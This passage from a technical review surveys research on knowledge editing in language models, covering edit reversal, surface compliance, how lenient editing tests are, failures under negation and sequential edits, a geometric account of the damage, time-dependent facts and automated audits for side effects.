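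This is good evidence that the original answers survive editing, though this is perhaps not very surprising for ROME, which changes one matrix in one layer. Recovery was incomplete, with the most probable next token matching the original model's in 60% to 78% of unseen cases. For relations absent from training, the mask reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT2-XL but only 59% on Llama-3.2.

### Recovering an answer and recovering the distribution

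Editing a fact and then editing it back can make the original answer the most probable one again but leave the probabilities of other answers wrong. RoundEdit concerns those other probabilities, so testing whether the damage is reversible requires checking the whole distribution.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, measured both. Their method needs no training, no original weights and no information about the edit. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

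W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to the model's weights. This matrix is often strong, so much of it should appear among the largest pieces of the edited weight matrix. Youssef and colleagues delete the k largest pieces and keep the rest. To measure how well this restores the original distribution, they calculate the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and repaired models, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

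With ROME edits and k = 15, the results were:

| Model | Original next token returns (%) | Edited answer remains (%) | KL before reversal | KL after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 93.87 | 0.97 | 6.038 | 0.009 |
| GPT-J | 78.71 | 2.26 | 11.567 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.00 | 6.45 | 10.068 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.58 | 24.52 | 8.988 | 1.534 |

On GPT2-XL the recovery is nearly complete, which is hard to reconcile with the word "irreversible", since Li and colleagues used the same model and method. Recovery is weaker on the newer models. Removing an edit is easier than recovering the old answer. In one Llama-3 example, the edit had changed the musician Doug Paisley's citizenship to Belgium. The repaired model continued the prompt with "the United States" instead of the original model's "Canada".

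Other editing methods are harder to reverse this way. For AlphaEdit, which keeps its changes away from directions that matter to stored facts, the best result on Llama-3-8B was 64%. That result required deleting 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, which probably removes much besides the edit.

Deleting the largest pieces also removes every edit, including the wanted ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* instead shrinks individual entries within those pieces, chosen to affect particular edits. In one test on CounterFact, the researchers made 100 ROME edits and tried to undo 50. For those 50, the model's top answer then matched the original model's in 96% of cases on GPT2-XL and 76% on Llama-3-8B. For the other 50, it still matched the edited model's in 74% and 84% of cases. The user has to specify which edits to undo, and the method's target is only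 an approximation of the original model, made by deleting the largest pieces.

The same study compared this with editing the unwanted facts again, as RoundEdit does. Re-editing protected the wanted edits worse on ZsRE but better on CounterFact. The re-edits targeted the full set of next-token probabilities from the approximate original, whereas RoundEdit targets one answer. For the 50 unwanted edits on GPT2-XL, re-editing reduced the KL divergence relative to the original model from 3.182 to 0.125. A further edit can therefore restore much of a distribution if it targets that distribution.

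None of these studies reports RoundEdit's own scores after reversal, so how well the methods restore the balance among several right answers remains untested. A KL divergence near zero means there is little distortion in the next-token probabilities, but many answers are several tokens long.

### Surface compliance and repeated editing

If an edit only suppresses the old answer, a different kind of question might bring it back. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions that offer the edited model two options: its answer from before the edit and the new answer. Some versions add "uncertain" as a third option.

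They use the term *surface compliance* for cases in which a model produces the new answer when it writes freely but doesn't choose it from the list. In their example, an edited model writes that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe", but chooses "New Gods", its original answer, when given both options.

They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three recent methods: AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer in 72.5% of cases but chose it in only 41.9%, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. The figures for UltraEdit were 58.5% and 37.3%. AlphaEdit did much better, at 78.0% and 79.4%, so editing does not always lead to surface compliance.

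Even AlphaEdit's edits were easy to override. When the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. This is consistent with Holmov and colleagues' finding that old answers survive an edit.

Gu and colleagues treat failure on the multiple-choice test as a sign that the edit did not really change the model's memory. This conclusion may be too strong, because the list of options shows the model the old answer, and an edit may fail to carry over to a new question format. The cause of the failure matters less in practice, since users ask questions in many formats.

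Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts three times. The first round wrote in correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third wrote the correct answers in again. These are the percentages of questions on which the model chose the answer that the latest round had written in:

| Method | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
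| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

In the third round, AlphaEdit repeated the first round's edits but recovered only part of their effect. Gu and colleagues attribute this to residue from the conflicting edits, which they say permanently makes the model's memory less reversible.

The experiment shows only that re-editing can fail to return a model to an earlier edited state. It doesn't test whether removing the edits would recover the original model, because the third round tries to restore answers implanted in the first round, not those learned in the original training. The loss might also come partly from the number of edits, which reached 3,000 by the end. Suresh and Hariharan found AlphaEdit stable up to about that number, so this is probably not the main cause. A control that edited 1,000 unrelated facts in the second round would settle the question.

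## Tests closer to real use, and a theory of the damage

Most editing tests measure something narrower than the text a user would read, such as whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models could write the right answer on their own. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, picked out the ones each model got wrong, and edited in the right answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% reported in earlier studies.

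Two methods lower that average. GRACE, which keeps edits in a lookup table outside the weights, scored 1.2%, and WISE, which stores them in added parameters, scored 21.6%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, still far below their usual results. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because the same questions gave an average across three models of 95.6% under the usual editing test and 38.9% under the stricter one.

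### How teacher forcing raises scores

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the correct answer's earlier tokens in place of the model's own. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name as one token, and the edited model starts with "Albert". The tester counts one error and supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The model scores two out of three, though without teacher forcing it would probably have written "Albert Einstein".

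Yang and colleagues found that the usual tests are lenient in three other ways. The tests repeat the bare question from the edit, while real prompts often include instructions. They give credit for each matching token, even if the whole answer is wrong. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so nothing the model writes after that counts.

The researchers varied these conditions on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it. Figures are percentages. FT-M is a variant of fine-tuning.

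| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points and WISE's by about 25. Letting the model decide when to stop lowers the scores more, by about 23 points for ROME and 37 for WISE. The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points when the prompt has no instructions.

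After a correct answer, the edited models often repeated themselves or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A reader can still get the answer from a repeated name, so the strictest score may understate what an edit achieved. But the lenient scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. Likewise, success rates near 100% on RoundEdit don't show that GPT-J would have written the new answer unaided.

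Results were much worse after 1,000 sequential edits. Average reliability over the three models was about 9%, and most of that came from FT-M, which scored 40.5%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model. FT-M kept more of the new facts but damaged other facts, and its locality score on Llama-3-8B was 0.4%.

### Correcting answers the model got wrong

A model can also pass an editing test because it already knew the answer. Before editing, Llama2-7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions on three popular editing datasets. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced HalluEditBench, a benchmark built from real model errors.

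The researchers turned Wikidata facts on 26 topics into questions and asked them of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model gave more than 12,000 wrong answers. The researchers sampled about 2,000 of these per model and tried to correct them with seven editing methods. Because the sample includes only questions the model got wrong, an unedited model scores zero and any success comes from the edit.

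They left out questions with several right answers because it is hard to tell whether a model's answer is wrong. This is sensible, but it means the benchmark can't detect the distortion that RoundEdit measures.

FT-M scored essentially 100% on the three older datasets, but on HalluEditBench it corrected only about 60% of the errors of Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. MEMIT's scores fell similarly. The most successful methods were GRACE and in-context editing (ICE), which both leave the original weights unchanged. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt.

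But GRACE did worse than the unedited model on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed forms of the question. It apparently needs a prompt very close to the one it stored, which probably explains how it could rank first here and last in the tests by Yang and colleagues. They found that adding instructions to the prompt lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing.

Huang and colleagues also asked questions that require up to six steps of inference. Most methods did worse on these than no editing, and even ICE helped only marginally. When a user repeatedly said the answer was wrong, models edited with ICE also retained the corrected fact less well than models edited by other methods.

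### Adding the word "not"

After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not do the same for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine methods from the same family as ROME and MEMIT, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

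On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact edits, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. The researchers then edited the model with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". Given the ordinary prompt, the model edited with MEMIT still gave the answer that the edit had negated, "English" in this example, in 81.5% of cases.

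The design of these methods makes the result less surprising. The edit takes effect at "Darrieux", before the model has read "is" or "is not", so the edited layers produce the same output there in both cases. The "not" can affect only the processing of later tokens. Editing with a negated sentence has a similar problem, because the method still searches for a value that makes "English" the likely next word.

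Liu and colleagues describe the methods as failing on all four of their datasets, but their figures vary. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. Their main results also compare edited models only with one another. If the unedited model tends to complete "is not" with "French", part of the failure comes from how the model handles negation in general.

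They also asked edited models to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but judged the statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. This gap resembles the surface compliance that Gu and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't depend on the word "not".

### Many edits in a row

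*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 editing methods on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, though not every method on every model. The models received long sequences of edits and answered questions in their own words. A larger language model then rated whether the meaning of each answer was right. Its ratings matched those of human raters on 96% of a sample of 250 answers.

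For comparison, they included a retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which keeps new facts as text outside the model. For each question, SCR looks up relevant facts, filters them and adds them to the prompt. Three of the study's five authors had introduced SCR the year before.

These are the reliability scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, as percentages, after different numbers of edits:

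| Method | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT looks almost as good after 500 edits as after 10, but by 1,000 it has collapsed. AlphaEdit declines slowly, but its decline starts well before 3,000 edits, the point up to which Suresh and Hariharan found it stable.

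After the full dataset of edits, AlphaEdit's reliability was 69.49 but its portability was only 8.58, compared with 3.68 for the unedited model and 46.41 for SCR. The edited model could usually repeat a new fact but could seldom use it. AlphaEdit was also sensitive to its settings. Changing one regularization coefficient from 10 to 1 lowered its reliability on this model from 66.72 to 37.20, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct it scored close to zero in sequential editing with either value.

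The researchers repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. These are the results of sequential editing on ZsRE:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 | 6.47 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 | 24.16 |
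| GRACE | 38.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.03 | 15.13 |
| SCR | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 | 60.19 |

Ren and colleagues scored locality as the percentage of unrelated questions answered correctly, and the unedited model scored only 15.50. SCR's locality score of 15.50 therefore shows no measurable loss, while AlphaEdit's 8.00 means that about half of the original correct answers were lost. A method that perfectly preserved the model and got everything else right would average about 79, not 100.

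Written reasoning can lead a model away from an edited answer. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, from Oedipus to Dagobert. The model's output began with "Dagobert?" but then identified Eteocles as a Frankish king and gave "Clovis I" as the answer.

AlphaEdit did little harm to reasoning in general. After 100 edits, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 53.47% to 53.12%, and its average on three broader tests from 54.24% to 52.88%. Most of the second drop came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy fell from 28.79% to 24.75%. ROME reduced the mathematics average to 50.73% after 10 edits and to zero after 100.

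Retrieval has drawbacks too. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR took about twice as long as AlphaEdit to answer a question, though it needed almost no time to add a fact and AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds. SCR's reliability also fell as its store grew, from 97.0% with 10 facts to 84.8% with 1,000. When the model also had 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, reliability rose only slightly, to 85.3%, and the average over all four tests fell from 56.3 to 51.2.

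All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests on models that are small by current standards, so it doesn't establish how editing would perform in a deployed commercial product.

### Why a small change might spread

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. It starts with the vectors that one layer of a model produces for n inputs. Subtracting their average and applying singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ. Along each direction, the vectors typically differ from the average by σ/√n, so they vary very little where σ is small.

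If an edit shifts the layer's output by c along some direction, the relative change is the size of the shift divided by the typical signal:

R = √n|c| / σ

With 10,000 inputs and a shift of 0.02, √n is 100 and the numerator of R is 2. Along a direction with σ = 500, the typical signal is 5 and R is 0.004, which is negligible. Along a direction with σ = 1, the typical signal is 0.01 and R is 2, so the disturbance is twice the signal.

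Real models have directions far weaker than that. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the singular values range from less than 0.00001 to 302.6. If successive edits push the same way along a weak direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. The researchers suggest that this changes the relative positions of the vectors that later layers receive, harming knowledge and reasoning unrelated to the edits.

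The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is "dimensional collapse", meaning the model's internal vectors vary very little along some directions. The second is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to work. The third is that those directions stay roughly fixed for a short run of edits. Ren and colleagues found that they drift quickly under sequential editing, and think this makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts.

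Their evidence for a link between R and performance is mixed. As the number of edits rose, larger values of R went with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because distortion and damage both tend to increase as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

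The measurements after a single edit fit the theory poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one AlphaEdit edit raised R above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in the layers measured, compared with fewer than 0.4% for one MEND edit. Yet MEND had collapsed by the tenth edit, while AlphaEdit still worked after hundreds, possibly because a large R in a direction need not matter if the model makes little use of it. The theory doesn't identify which directions are important.

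Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis. They say their results are no reason to reject weight editing altogether, since it may still work under tight constraints or with better regularization.

### Facts that keep changing

An edit doesn't specify when a fact is true. Between January 2024 and September 2025, the title of world's richest person passed back and forth among Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. An up-to-date model should give the right answer for the current holder and still give Bill Gates for March 2014.

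In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) built a benchmark from dated events of this kind in ten fields, covering January 2024 to October 2025. They compared editing with retrieval and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of correct answers. The overall score also includes questions that combine several recent facts and questions on common misconceptions.

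| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.95 | 11.31 | 21.17 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 11.91 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 15.44 |
| LoRA | 35.14 | 71.15 | 32.17 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 | 38.68 |
| Time-aware retrieval | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.64 |

ROME and MEMIT made the model worse, even on the recent facts they were supposed to add. LoRA added many of those facts but somewhat lowered accuracy on older ones. Plain retrieval did better still on recent facts but lowered accuracy on older ones as much as ROME did, perhaps because recent documents in the prompt interfered with the model's recall of facts from its training.

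The researchers' own time-aware method looks for facts from the period in the question and arranges them on a timeline. It also prompts the model for older events stored in its weights. In a test with GPT-4o, removing this step cut accuracy on the older facts from 63.96% to 6.31%. Because this kind of retrieval still relies on knowledge in the weights, it works best with a model whose original knowledge is intact.

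### Searching for changes nobody predicted

Every test so far looks for damage in places that someone chose beforehand. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe an automated audit that starts without a list of expected faults:

1. The original and the changed model both respond to the same prompts, grouped by topic.
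2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes one difference between the two models.
3. A second language model sees new responses without knowing which model wrote them and uses the proposed difference to tell them apart.
4. A statistical test keeps only the differences that work on the new responses, with a correction for the number of proposals.

As a check, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The audit identified the persona in every run, even without the prompts written for that persona.

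They then applied the audit to a model before and after knowledge editing and averaged the results over repeated runs. The audit confirmed about 41 of 135 proposed differences on prompts about personality and opinions, 37 of 50 on prompts meant to elicit stereotypes, and 13 of 15 on questions about common misconceptions. For comparison, training a model on another model's reasoning, a much broader change, produced 108, 25 and 13 confirmed differences on the same three sets.

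The differences after editing were often subtle. On the personality prompts, the second language model scored an average of 0.63 at telling the two models apart, where guessing would score 0.5. Pope and colleagues report both intended and unexpected changes across the interventions they studied. The counts cover differences of any kind, including tone and style, so they are not error counts.
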